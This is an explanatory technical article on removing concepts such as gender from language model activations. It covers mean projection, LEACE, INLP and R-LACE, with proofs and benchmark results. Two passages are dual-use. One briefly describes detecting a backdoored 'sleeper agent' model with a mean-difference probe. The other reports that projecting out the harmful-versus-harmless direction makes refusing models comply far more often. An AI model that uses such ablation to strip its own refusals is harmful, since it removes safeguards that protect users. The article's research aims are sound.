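# When a Mean-Difference Direction Is Enough to Remove a Concept from a Model

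## What it means to remove a concept from a model

Concept removal, or concept erasure, means editing the numbers a language model computes internally so that they no longer carry a chosen piece of information about the input, such as the gender of the person a text describes or whether the text is toxic. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) states the aim as removing one concept while preserving the other information in those numbers. Preserving the other information is the hard part. The simplest method takes a few lines of code. It averages the internal numbers separately over inputs that have the concept and inputs that lack it, subtracts one average from the other to get a direction, and removes the component along that direction from every input's internal numbers. Other methods train an adversary against the edit, or solve for the smallest edit that works. Whether they are worth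 the extra work depends a good deal on what the removal is for.

Much of the early work was about fairness. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) wrote *Null It Out* with hiring and loan decisions in mind. These decisions should not depend on an applicant's race, gender or age, and a classifier that receives no information about gender cannot use it. Researchers also remove a concept to find out whether a model relies on it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) deleted one kind of grammatical information at a time and measured how much worse a model became at predicting words. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, uses the same before-and-after comparison to estimate how much a symptom influences a model's diagnosis.

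A more recent motive is to change a model's behaviour, for example to make it less sycophantic (less inclined to tell users what they want to hear). Another is to protect privacy. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers hospitals that share numerical summaries of chest X-rays so that others can detect collapsed lungs. A recipient could also use them, without authorisation, to infer which patients had a chest tube.

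### Activations, probes and projections

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called the activation and written X, for every token (a word or a piece of one). Many of these experiments use BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. In its standard small version, each activation has 768 entries. Geometrically, an activation is a point in a space with one dimension per entry.

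The concept is given as a label, Z, which is 1 for inputs that have the concept and 0 for inputs that do not. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept more broadly, as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across contexts, and allows for concepts that no human has a word for. Removal by averaging needs labelled examples, so it works only for concepts that somebody can label. The resulting direction depends on those examples and on the place in the model chosen for computing it. For example, *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) takes one sycophancy direction from the last prompt token at layer 15 and another from the averaged response tokens at layer 20.

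Two dimensions are enough to show how everything works, and the following example will serve throughout. Half of the inputs have the concept, and their activations average (1, 1). The other half lack it, and theirs average (−1, −1). The mean difference, written δ, is the first average minus the second:

δ = (1, 1) − (−1, −1) = (2, 2).

Individual activations scatter around these averages, and the covariance matrix describes the scatter. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Off the diagonal stands the covariance of the two coordinates: the average product of their deviations, positive when they tend to rise together and zero when neither rises or falls with the other. Within each class of the example, the first coordinate has variance 9, the second has variance 1, and their covariance is 0. This is the within-class covariance.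 The total covariance, written Σ, describes the scatter of all inputs together, ignoring the labels. It is larger, because the class averages themselves lie apart. Each sits one unit from the overall average of (0, 0) in both coordinates, which adds 1 to every entry:

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

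The off-diagonal entry is 1 because the two coordinates are correlated over all inputs. They are uncorrelated within each class, so the correlation comes entirely from both being higher on average when the concept is present.

To find out whether activations carry a concept, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts Z from X. A linear probe compares a weighted sum of the coordinates with a threshold. A nonlinear probe, typically a small neural network, can draw curved boundaries. In the example, suppose each class follows a normal distribution. A linear probe that answers "concept present" whenever the second coordinate is positive is right about 84% of the time, because the class averages lie 2 apart and the standard deviation is 1. The same rule applied to the first coordinate is right only 63% of the time, because the gap is still 2 but the standard deviation is 3. δ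 points equally along both coordinates, so it does not show which of them predicts the concept better.

*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that a probe can reach high accuracy by memorising which words go with which label, so researchers often train a second probe on random labels for comparison. Simple probes can still be very good detectors. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in its input. MacDiarmid's team took the mean difference between prompts in which the assistant answers yes to a question such as whether it is doing something dangerous and prompts in which it answers no. They then scored new inputs by their component along that direction. A randomly chosen triggered input outscored a randomly chosen ordinary one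 more than 99 times in 100.

Removal uses the same component, but subtracts it. Mean projection replaces each activation X with

X′ = X − [(X·δ) / (δ·δ)] δ,

where the dot stands for multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Take the point (4, 2), an input with the concept that lies one standard deviation above its class average in each coordinate. Here X·δ = 4×2 + 2×2 = 12 and δ·δ = 8, so the edit subtracts 1.5 times δ, or (3, 3), and leaves (1, −1). Now take an input without the concept that deviates from its own class average in exactly the same way, the point (2, 0). For this one X·δ = 4, the edit subtracts (1, 1), and the result is again (1, −1). Two inputs that differed only in the concept have become the same point. Both class averages move to (0, 0), and every edited activation lies on the line where the two coordinates sum to zero.

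Of the (3, 3) that the edit removed from the first point, only (1, 1) came from the class average. The other (2, 2) was that input's own deviation from the average, so the edit may also have removed information unrelated to the concept.

Shrinking the component along δ instead of deleting it does not protect against a probe trained after the edit. If the edit halves the component, the new probe can double its weight on that component. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) generalizes this argument to a family of soft filters that shrink some directions without deleting any. These filters are invertible, so every linear score that was available before the edit is still available after it.

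### From word embeddings to LEACE

Projecting a concept out is an older idea than today's language models. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) worked with word embeddings, which assign each word one fixed list of numbers. They took the differences between ten pairs of words such as "she" and "he", found the main direction these differences share, and projected it out of words that should be gender-neutral, such as "nurse".

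Choosing the pairs by hand left a lot of gender information behind, so Ravfogel and colleagues learned the directions from data. Their iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, projects out the direction it uses, and repeats until no new classifier does better than guessing. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) replaced the repetition with R-LACE, an adversarial search for the projection that most reduces the best linear classifier's performance. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) introduced mean projection, which trains no classifiers and needed only one projection to hide gender from linear classifiers, where INLP needed 10 to 15. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) derived least-squares concept erasure, a formula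 for the edit that prevents every linear probe from recovering the concept with the smallest mean squared change to the activations.

Researchers began with simple differences, spent two years on trained classifiers, and then returned to a difference of averages with a better understanding of why it works.

### Four meanings of "enough"

Whether the mean difference is enough depends on what "enough" means. It could mean that no linear probe can detect the concept any more, that no probe of any kind can, that the edit does no more damage to anything else than necessary, or that the concept no longer affects the model's behavior. An edit can meet one of these standards and fail another.

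Blocking linear probes is the goal with the cleanest theory. This goal is called linear guardedness, which means that no linear predictor of the concept does better than the best constant guess under any convex loss, such as squared error or logistic loss. The mean difference is enough here because linear guardedness is equivalent to equal class averages, which mean projection produces. The guarantee covers only the data used to fit the edit, since new inputs will have slightly different averages. He and colleagues point out the same limit for LEACE, which rests on the same condition.

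An edit can block every linear probe for a concept and still cause severe collateral damage, the loss of other information or abilities. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) removed part-of-speech information, divided into 45 fine-grained tags, from BERT. INLP took 765 projections, in activations with 768 entries, and the model's accuracy at predicting words fell from 94% to 15%. Mean projection and LEACE took 45 projections each and left accuracy at 65% and 71%, respectively. To see how much of the drop was due to losing part-of-speech information, the researchers also removed equally many random directions. Removing 45 had almost no effect, but removing 765 lowered accuracy to 5%, below the INLP result, which is therefore no evidence that BERT needs part-of-speech information. On this test, mean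 projection did far less damage than INLP and somewhat more than LEACE. In general, how much more damage it does than LEACE depends on how the activations co-vary.

If the goal is privacy, a concept should be hidden from nonlinear probes as well as linear ones. After INLP, a linear classifier could no longer tell male-associated from female-associated words in a set of word embeddings; its accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%. But when Ravfogel and colleagues trained a small neural network on the same edited embeddings, its accuracy was 85.0%. Haghighatkhah and colleagues repeated the experiment with mean projection, and the network's accuracy was 81.6%. Both methods had removed only the gender information that a linear classifier can use. Two classes can have the same average and still differ in spread or shape, which nonlinear probes can detect.

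Testing for such leakage is open-ended because one kind of probe may miss what another finds. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) presents a nonlinear eraser and tests its output with a neural network, a kernel classifier and a nearest-neighbour classifier. On a set of short biographies, all three predicted gender with accuracy only 0.6 to 3.1 percentage points higher than always guessing the more common gender. This is a strong result, but it covers only the probes tried.

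If someone computes the edit from a dataset and then publishes that same dataset in edited form, readers may be able to recover the original classes. Johansson (2024), in *What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?*, shows that edited points tend to end up close to points with the opposite label. This happens because the projection makes the two class averages coincide exactly, so leaving out a single point shifts its class's average away from it, and the other class's average is then nearer. By grouping points that are unlike each other, Johansson could often recover the original classes perfectly, most easily when the activations had many more dimensions than the dataset had points. Computing the projection from a separate set of examples avoids the problem.

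Removing a concept from a model's activations may not change what the model does, because activations can contain information that the model never uses. Elazar and colleagues found that a linear probe on BERT's activations identified the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always giving the more common answer. Removing that information left word-prediction accuracy at 94%. A probe also read coarse part-of-speech information easily, but removing it cut word-prediction accuracy to 62%, while removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 90%. Probe accuracy did not predict which removal would affect word prediction. Unchanged behaviour also doesn't prove that a model ignores a concept. As Barez and colleagues note, the model may hold a second copy of the information or reach the same output another way.

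An erased concept can also become detectable again later in the model. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) reports an experiment that used LEACE to erase a measure of spatial extent partway through a model. After one attention sub-layer, which moves information between token positions, a linear probe could recover the measure nearly as well as without the erasure. LEACE's guarantee applied to the average over all tokens, but not to the individual activations that entered the next computation.

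## Blocking every linear probe

Mean projection makes the two class averages equal, which is both necessary and sufficient to block every linear probe. The proof takes a few lines.

A linear probe gives each activation a score, w·X + b, where w holds one weight per coordinate and b is a constant. A loss function measures how badly the score fits the label, and training chooses w and b to make the average loss small. Squared error, logistic loss and most other common losses are convex, meaning the loss at the average of two scores is never higher than the average of the two losses. If all the weights are zero, the probe gives every input the same score, b.

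Write p for the share of inputs that have the concept, and μ₁ and μ₀ for the average activations with and without it, so that δ = μ₁ − μ₀. The central theorem of *LEACE* is that the following statements are equivalent, provided both classes occur:

- No linear probe has a lower average loss than the best constant guess, under any convex loss. This is linear guardedness.
- The class averages are equal, so δ = 0.
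- Every coordinate of the activation has zero covariance with the concept label.

### The proof

Start with equal averages and take any linear probe. Because the score is linear, the average score within a class is the score of the class average. Jensen's inequality, the general form of the convexity property above, then implies that replacing every activation with its class average can only lower the loss or leave it unchanged. With squared error, for example, two inputs labelled 1 that score 0 and 2 have a loss of 1 each, but if both had the average score of 1 they would have no loss at all. For a loss function ℓ, this gives

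average of ℓ(w·X + b, Z) ≥ p ℓ(w·μ₁ + b, 1) + (1 − p) ℓ(w·μ₀ + b, 0).

If μ₁ = μ₀, both terms on the right contain the same score. The right-hand side is then the loss of a constant guess, so the probe does no better than the best constant guess.

For the other direction, it is enough to find one convex loss under which a probe gains something whenever δ is not zero. Logistic loss will do. It converts the score into a predicted probability q that the concept is present, and its derivative with respect to the score is q − Z. The best constant guess predicts p for every input. At that point, the derivative of the average loss with respect to the weights is

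average of (p − Z)X = p(pμ₁ + (1 − p)μ₀) − pμ₁ = −p(1 − p)δ.

At a minimum of the loss, this derivative must be zero. If δ is not zero, moving the weights slightly in the direction of δ lowers the loss, so the constant guess is not the best linear probe. In the running example, p is ½ and δ is (2, 2), so the derivative is (−½, −½), and giving both coordinates a small positive weight lowers the loss.

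The covariance between the activation X and the label Z is the average of XZ minus the product of the averages of X and Z, which equals p(1 − p)δ. This is the negative of the derivative found earlier, and it is zero exactly when δ is zero.

The covariance form is useful when the label is a number, such as a toxicity rating between 0 and 1, because there are no two classes to average. In that case, *LEACE* extends the guarantee only to squared error. *MidSteer* (2026) also starts from the covariance form. It treats steering, which changes a model's output by editing its activations, as a search for the smallest affine edit that meets a chosen constraint on the covariance between activations and concept labels.

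If edited activations have the same average for men and women, a hiring model that computes a linear score from them will give both groups the same average score, whatever weights it uses. This is a limited form of fairness, because the shares of men and women who score above a cut-off can still differ.

### Which edits work

An affine edit multiplies the activation by a matrix P and adds a constant vector c, so that X′ = PX + c. The class averages become Pμ₁ + c and Pμ₀ + c, so their difference is Pδ. An affine edit therefore blocks every linear probe if and only if Pδ = 0.

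Mean projection passes this test because it removes each vector's component along δ, which reduces δ itself to zero. The argument depends only on the class means, so the classes can be skewed, split into clumps or unequal in spread. A covariance matrix is needed only to limit unintended changes to the vectors.

Many edits meet this condition. Setting every activation to zero, for example, blocks all linear probes but also erases everything else in the activations. LEACE is the edit with Pδ = 0 that changes the activations least. Mean projection and LEACE therefore give the same protection against linear probes but differ in what else they change.

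Projecting out a direction other than δ fails the test. In the running example, the first coordinate is noisier than the second, so the best linear classifier gives the second coordinate nine times as much weight. INLP would project out that classifier's direction, (1, 9), which changes δ from (2, 2) to roughly (1.76, −0.20). A new probe on the edited activations is still right about 62% of the time, down from 85%, so INLP needs another iteration.

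With k classes, all k averages have to coincide. Removing the differences between one class average and each of the others achieves this, and takes at most k − 1 directions, or fewer if the averages lie on a common line or plane. If two differences are not at right angles, projecting them out one after the other leaves part of the second in place. Recomputing the averages after each projection avoids this.

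*LEACE* deletes fewer dimensions than INLP, and the difference grows with the number of classes. It needed to delete 17 dimensions to remove information about 18 parts of speech from BERT's activations. Twenty rounds of INLP deleted 360, and a linear classifier could still predict the part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one.

### What equal averages leave open

Linear guardedness does not limit a probe's accuracy, because its guarantee covers only convex losses and the number of mistakes is not a convex loss. A score barely on the wrong side of the threshold counts as one mistake, the same as a score far beyond it.

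In a one-dimensional example, the activation is 3 with probability ¼ and −1 otherwise when the concept is present, and −3 with probability ¼ and 1 otherwise when it is absent. Both averages are 0, yet the rule "negative means the concept is present" is right 75% of the time. Logistic regression does not find this rule, because any small weight that favours it lowers the loss slightly on the many points near zero and raises it just as much on the few points far away.

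Moving the rare points further out makes the rule more accurate. If the value with the concept is 99 with probability 1/100 and −1 otherwise, and the value without it is again the mirror image, the averages are still equal and the rule is right 99% of the time. In *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss*, Ben-David, Loker and colleagues (2012) used four-point examples of this kind to prove the stronger result that, for any convex loss, training can settle on a classifier that is nearly always wrong even though another threshold on the same line is nearly always right.

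These examples are contrived, but a difference in spread is enough to produce a milder version. If both classes follow normal distributions with average 0, one with standard deviation 3 and the other with standard deviation 1, the best single threshold classifies about 62% of inputs correctly. Equal averages also do not force the AUROC of every linear score down to the chance level of 0.5, as He and colleagues note. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen input with the concept outscores a randomly chosen one without it. In the first four-point example, scoring by −X gives an AUROC of 0.56.

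How much this matters depends on who is probing the activations. Most researchers train probes with logistic regression or another convex loss, and the theorem covers those. Finding the most accurate threshold requires minimising mistakes directly, which is NP-hard in general for linear classifiers in many dimensions. It is easy along a single known direction, because one can try every threshold.

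Outliers cause the problem in the four-point examples. A few extreme values pull a class's average away from most of its points, so making the averages equal does little to mix the bulk of the two classes. Haghighatkhah and colleagues therefore proposed projecting out the difference between the two classes' Tukey medians instead. The Tukey median is a version of the median for many dimensions, defined as the location with the greatest Tukey depth. A location's Tukey depth is the smallest number of points that any flat boundary through it leaves on one side, including points on the boundary.

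After the projection, the two medians coincide, which limits the accuracy of every linear classifier. If we shift a classifier's boundary, without rotating it, until it passes through the shared median, each class has at least as many points on the wrong side as the depth of its median. Shifting the boundary back can correct these errors for only one class, so the classifier makes at least as many errors as the smaller of the two depths. That depth is at least m/(d + 1), rounded up, where m is the size of the smaller class and d is the number of dimensions.

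In practice the guarantee is very small. With 7,500 points per class in 300 dimensions, it is only 25 mistakes out of 15,000. No other single projection can guarantee more, because Haghighatkhah and colleagues constructed datasets on which the best classifier makes at most 25 mistakes whichever direction is projected out. Tukey medians also take a lot of computation in high dimensions, and projecting out their difference does not usually make the averages equal, so a probe trained with logistic loss may still find the concept. The average is therefore the better default, and the researchers recommend it.

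A classifier that chooses among more than two labels can also reveal a linearly guarded concept. Suppose inputs with the concept cluster around (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and inputs without it cluster around (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both class averages are (0, 0), so the concept is linearly guarded. Suppose also that a classifier trained for another task has four labels, one for each cluster. Each of its four scores is linear and has the same average in both classes, but picking the highest score is a nonlinear step, and the chosen label reveals the concept completely. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) proved that this can happen for a family of such arrangements. This result contradicts an assumption in earlier work that a language model's final layer could not recover an erased concept because that layer is linear. The model still has to choose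 one token from a large vocabulary, which is the same nonlinear step.

They also proved that a downstream classifier with two labels cannot leak the concept, but this result assumes that the edit already blocks predictors that apply a threshold, which equal averages do not ensure. In the first four-point example, a two-label classifier with its threshold at zero would reveal the concept 75% of the time.

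### How many examples the average needs

New inputs come from a wider population whose true mean difference is δ, and the projection removes only δ̂, an estimate of it from the data used to fit the edit. If the examples are independent, the average squared distance between the two is

$$E\|\hat\delta-\delta\|^2=\frac{\operatorname{trace}(\Sigma_0)}{n_0}+\frac{\operatorname{trace}(\Sigma_1)}{n_1}$$

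Here n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of examples without and with the concept, and Σ₀ and Σ₁ are the within-class covariance matrices. The trace of a covariance matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries, which are the variances of the coordinates. The formula holds because an average of n independent values has 1/n of the variance of a single value. In the running example, each trace is 9 + 1 = 10. With 50 examples per class, the expected squared error is 10/50 + 10/50 = 0.4, so the estimate is typically off by about 0.63, while δ has a length of 2.83.

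Projecting out δ̂ leaves the part of δ perpendicular to δ̂. Since the projection sends δ̂ to zero, this remainder has the same length as the part of the estimation error perpendicular to δ̂. For a strong concept, the amount left therefore depends on the size of the error and hardly at all on the concept's strength.

He and colleagues calculate this leftover in coordinates scaled so that activations within a class have a variance of about 1 in every direction. With d dimensions and n examples, a fraction p of which have the concept, its squared length is about (d − 1)/(np(1 − p)). For 768 dimensions and 10,000 examples, half of them with the concept, the class averages on new data are still about 0.55 standard deviations apart. A probe along the exact leftover direction could reach an AUROC of 0.65. With 100,000 examples, that AUROC falls to 0.55. Real probes usually do worse because they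 have to estimate the direction from examples.

Measurements on face photographs are consistent with these figures. He and colleagues fitted LEACE, which removes the same estimated difference, to 768-dimensional activations from four image models, using roughly 90,000 images at a time. Linear probes had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on the images used for fitting. On new images, the average AUROC over many facial attributes was between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the model.

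Rare concepts are much harder to remove this way, because most of the error in estimating δ comes from the smaller class. Suppose only 100 of 10,000 examples have the concept, and the true averages lie 2 standard deviations apart in 768 dimensions. The estimate of δ is then off by about 2.8 standard deviations, more than the length of δ itself. The projection removes a direction that is mostly noise, and the averages on new data remain about 1.6 standard deviations apart. A few thousand more examples with the concept would help, but another 10,000 without it would barely reduce the error.

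Chance accuracy on the fitting data is therefore not evidence that the edit removed the concept, because logistic regression must return a constant guess on that data however well the edit works on other inputs. Testing removal requires training and evaluating the probe on examples that weren't used to fit the edit, where sampling error alone would produce accuracy slightly above chance. If the probe does far better than the formula allows, the new inputs probably differ systematically from the old ones.

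### One projection against INLP on word embeddings

Haghighatkhah and colleagues compared mean projection with INLP on 300-dimensional GloVe word embeddings. They selected the 7,500 words closest to the direction from "she" to "he", the 7,500 closest to the opposite direction, and 7,500 neutral words. Before any edit, a linear classifier could sort the words perfectly.

For male and female words alone, one mean projection reduced the classifier's accuracy to 50.6%. INLP took 14 rounds to reach the same level. With the neutral words included, the researchers projected out two mean differences because there were three classes. Accuracy fell to 34.1%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing, and INLP reached 34.9% after 12 rounds. A small neural network could still predict gender from these embeddings after either edit.

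This was a fairly easy test for averaging, since the researchers had picked the gendered words by their closeness to a single direction. But INLP needed many more projections on the same words because it trained a support vector machine, which finds the widest gap between two classes. The direction of that gap depends mostly on the points near the boundary and little on the bulk of each class, so projecting that direction out can leave most of the two classes as far apart as before.

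The additional projections changed the embeddings in ways unrelated to gender. For 40 randomly chosen words, the researchers listed the three nearest neighbours before and after each edit. Mean projection replaced 8 of the 120 neighbours and INLP replaced 43. The nearest neighbours of the first name "Ruth" were originally Helen, Esther and Margaret, and all three remained after mean projection. After INLP they were Esther, Etting and Gehrig. Ruth Etting was a singer, and Lou Gehrig was Babe Ruth's teammate.

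INLP still looked better on some measures. SimLex-999 measures how well distances between embeddings match human ratings of word similarity, and a higher score is better. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), where the ideal score is zero, measures stereotypes, such as whether career words lie closer to male names and family words closer to female names.

| Measure | Unedited | Mean projection | INLP, 35 rounds |
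|---|---|---|---|
| SimLex-999 | 0.373 | 0.385 | 0.489 |
| WEAT, career and family | 0.738 | 0.173 | 0.008 |
| WEAT, maths and art | 0.584 | 0.191 | 0.084 |
| WEAT, science and art | 0.467 | 0.110 | −0.310 |

Most of INLP's improvement in SimLex score came from having fewer dimensions, rather than from finding subtler traces of gender that a single projection misses. Haghighatkhah and colleagues tested this by following mean projection with 34 projections along random directions, repeating the experiment 500 times. The score rose to 0.478 on average, and INLP's 0.489 was within the range of the random runs. Even 35 random projections with no gender removal raised it to 0.447.

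The stereotype scores behaved a little differently. Random projections after mean projection brought the career score down to INLP's level on average and the science score close to zero, while the maths score stayed slightly higher than INLP's. Random projections alone mostly made the scores worse, so removing gender first mattered. Once the mean difference was gone, however, INLP's further rounds did little more than random projections did. The tests are small, with about eight words in each group, and INLP's scores rose and fell from round to round before ending at the values in the table.

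Both methods left many stereotypes in place. For profession words such as "nurse", the researchers measured what percentage of the 100 nearest neighbours originally had the same gender bias as the profession. It was 85.2% before any edit, 74.5% after mean projection and 73.4% after INLP. Embeddings free of bias would give about 50%. The words no longer differed along any direction that a linear classifier could use, but words with the same stereotype were still close together.

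## Choosing between the mean difference and trained erasers

INLP needs many rounds because each round projects out the direction that best predicts the concept, but erasing the concept means removing the direction in which the class averages differ. These directions usually differ, and training a more accurate classifier does not make them match.

### The best direction for reading a concept

When a linear probe has weights w, the average scores of the two classes lie w·δ apart. Within a class, scores vary around their average with variance wᵀSw, where S is the within-class covariance. Fisher's linear discriminant analysis assumes that both classes share the same S and picks the weights that make the gap largest relative to the scatter:

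$$\text{maximise}\quad \frac{(w\cdot\delta)^2}{w^\top S\,w}$$

At the maximum, Sw is proportional to δ, so the best weights are S⁻¹δ up to scale. When S is diagonal, as in the running example, S⁻¹δ is each coordinate of δ divided by that coordinate's variance. The two coordinates are 2/9 and 2/1, so the discriminant direction is (1, 9).

Using the total covariance Σ instead of S gives the same direction. Σ equals S plus a multiple of δδᵀ, so Σ⁻¹δ differs from S⁻¹δ only in length. In the example, Σ⁻¹δ is (2/19, 18/19), which also points along (1, 9).

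If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, no classifier, linear or not, does better than a threshold along this direction. In the example, that threshold is right 85% of the time. The mean difference δ is mediocre for reading the concept, since a threshold along it is right only 74% of the time, which is worse than using the second coordinate alone.

### Why removing that direction is not enough

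Projecting out the discriminant direction removes only the part of δ that lies along it. It removes all of δ only if the two directions are parallel, which requires δ to be an eigenvector of the covariance matrix Σ, meaning that Σδ is a multiple of δ. This holds when an activation's deviation from its class average along δ is uncorrelated with its deviation in every direction perpendicular to δ. The condition is always met when activations vary equally in all directions around their class averages.

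The running example does not meet this condition. Projecting out (1, 9) leaves (1.76, −0.20) of δ, reducing its length only from 2.83 to 1.77, and a new probe is still right 62% of the time. Mean projection leaves none of δ and brings the best such probe down to 50%.

More of δ can survive when the scatter is more uneven. If the within-class variance in the widest direction is κ times the variance in the narrowest, up to (κ − 1)/(κ + 1) of δ's length can remain. This limit is 80% for the example, where κ is 9, and 98% for κ = 100. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues, 2026) also points out that the two directions align closely when κ is small.

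Pham and colleagues also compared the mean-difference and discriminant directions in language models that refuse harmful requests. Removing the mean difference between harmful and harmless instructions made the models comply far more often than removing the discriminant direction did. They suspect that 128 instructions of each kind were too few to estimate the covariance well. That is plausible, but removing even a perfectly estimated discriminant direction would generally have left some of the mean difference in place.

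### What INLP's extra rounds do

Ravfogel and colleagues designed INLP in 2020 to remove what one projection leaves behind. It trains a new classifier and projects again. Each new direction is at right angles to all the earlier ones, so for a binary concept every round removes one dimension.

The concept is gone once δ lies in the span of the removed directions. If the classifier finds the discriminant direction exactly each time, the first m rounds remove the space spanned by Σ⁻¹δ, Σ⁻²δ and so on up to Σ⁻ᵐδ. Including δ in that space takes as many rounds as there are different variances among the eigenvectors of Σ that δ has a component along. The running example takes two rounds. The second removes the direction (9, −1), which leaves no dimensions, so every activation becomes (0, 0), whereas mean projection would have kept a line. With 768 dimensions, it could take as many as 768 rounds,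 although the remaining difference usually becomes too small to detect long before that.

Training the classifier less closely to the labels would make it a better eraser by moving its direction towards δ. Heavy regularisation, which penalises large weights, has this effect. Stopping after a single gradient step from the best constant guess gives exactly the direction of δ, because the derivative there is a multiple of δ. The 2020 paper also compares INLP with partial least squares, an older method that finds the direction whose score has the largest covariance with the label. The paper calls partial least squares less suited to classification, but it is ideal for erasure because the direction it finds is δ, so one round is enough.

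INLP's use of many directions also led its inventors to conclude, wrongly, that models spread gender information over dozens to hundreds of directions. Two years later, Ravfogel and colleagues found that removing a single well-chosen direction completely hid gender from linear classifiers, so most of the earlier directions were artifacts of the method.

### R-LACE as a game

The method that found the single direction was R-LACE. It treats erasure as a game between a classifier, which tries to predict the concept, and a projection P, which tries to stop it:

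$$\max_{P}\ \min_{w}\ \sum_{n}\ \ell\big(w\cdot Px_n,\; y_n\big)$$

Here xₙ is the activation of example n, yₙ is its concept label, and P ranges over the orthogonal projections that remove k dimensions. The user chooses k, ideally the smallest value that makes the classifier's loss as high as possible. INLP optimizes only the classifier, then projects out the directions it learned.

Searching over projections directly is awkward because the average of two projections is usually not a projection. R-LACE therefore searches a larger, convex set called the Fantope, which contains all symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and add up to the number of dimensions kept. These matrices can shrink a direction without deleting it. The algorithm alternates between a gradient step on the classifier to lower its loss and a gradient step on the matrix P to raise that loss. After each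 step on P, it moves P to the nearest point in the Fantope. At the end, it rounds P to a true projection.

Training an eraser takes some care. In the word-embedding experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues ran 50,000 iterations. The loss did not settle smoothly, so after every 1,000 batches they froze the projection matrix P, trained a classifier to convergence against it, and recorded the classifier's loss. They kept the P with the highest classifier loss.

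For some losses, no search is necessary. With squared error, the best single direction to remove is Xᵀy, the sum of the activations weighted by their labels. If the activations average zero, Xᵀy is the covariance between activation and label multiplied by the number of examples. For a binary concept, that covariance is a multiple of δ, so removing Xᵀy is the same as mean projection. The R-LACE paper also uses this formula to prove that INLP is wasteful, because INLP's first direction, (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, is generally not Xᵀy. The two directions differ in the same way as Σ⁻¹δ and δ.

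The condition about the overall average matters because the classifier in the paper's formulas has no intercept, the constant b that lets a probe shift its threshold. Suppose every activation in the running example moves 10 units along the first coordinate, so that the class averages are (11, 1) and (9, −1). With labels 1 and 0, Xᵀy now points along (11, 1). After projecting out that direction, no linear predictor without an intercept can get a lower squared error than always predicting 0, but a probe with an intercept is still right about 81% of the time. Subtracting the overall average first fixes the problem. Mean projection avoids it because a shift shared by both classes cancels out of δ.

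### The exact solution is mean projection

With logistic loss, there is no general formula for the game's solution, but the solution is known for a binary concept and k = 1. An orthogonal projection that removes the direction of a unit vector v turns δ into δ − (v·δ)v, which is zero only if v is parallel to δ. Linear guardedness requires equal class averages, so mean projection is the only orthogonal projection removing one direction that achieves it.

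Adversarial training, if solved exactly, must also arrive at mean projection. No projection can raise the best classifier's loss above that of a constant guess. Mean projection reaches this limit, and with logistic loss and an intercept, any other choice of v leaves some mean difference that the classifier can use. Optimizing over the larger Fantope gives the same solution. To remove δ completely, one eigenvalue has to be 0, and the others can add up to the required total only if they all equal 1, which makes the matrix an ordinary projection.

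When R-LACE and mean projection differ, the cause is how R-LACE was trained. The search may have stopped early or used only part of the data, or the classifier may have lacked an intercept. Hinge loss, which support vector machines use, can also cause a difference. If one class is more common everywhere in the activation space, a constant guess can minimize hinge loss even though the class averages differ. Removing a direction then can't increase the classifier's loss, so R-LACE may settle on a direction other than δ.

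The results on word embeddings fit this account. R-LACE reduced the accuracy of gender prediction to almost 50% by removing one dimension, and removing up to 20 made little difference. On words selected in the same way, Haghighatkhah and colleagues also needed to remove only one direction, the mean difference.

### Gender in short biographies

A harder test uses short biographies from the web, each labelled with the person's gender and profession. Ravfogel and colleagues removed gender from BERT's last-layer activation for each biography, then fitted a logistic regression classifier to predict the profession. They measured bias by the true-positive-rate gap, which is the difference between the share of men and the share of women in a profession whom the classifier identifies correctly. The figures below are root mean squares of this gap over all professions.

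| Edit | Dimensions removed | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.3% | 79.1% | 0.145 |
| R-LACE | 1 | 52.5% | 78.9% | 0.109 |
| R-LACE | 100 | 52.8% | 77.3% | 0.102 |
| INLP | 1 | 99.0% | 79.1% | 0.137 |
| INLP | 100 | 53.2% | 71.9% | 0.099 |

Always guessing the more common gender gives 53.5% accuracy. One round of INLP did almost nothing to hide gender, and 100 rounds hid it but lowered profession accuracy by 7 percentage points. R-LACE hid gender by removing one dimension, with almost no loss in profession accuracy. Letting it remove 100 dimensions mainly did harm, which makes sense because the gender classifier is already at its worst once δ is gone, so the adversarial game provides no basis for choosing the other 99.

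The same experiment included a more traditional adversarial method, which trains BERT itself so that an attached gender classifier fails. The attached classifier's accuracy was below 55%, but new classifiers trained afterwards on the same activations predicted gender with more than 99% accuracy. An adversary's failure is weak evidence of erasure, because it may fail only because the representation kept changing during training.

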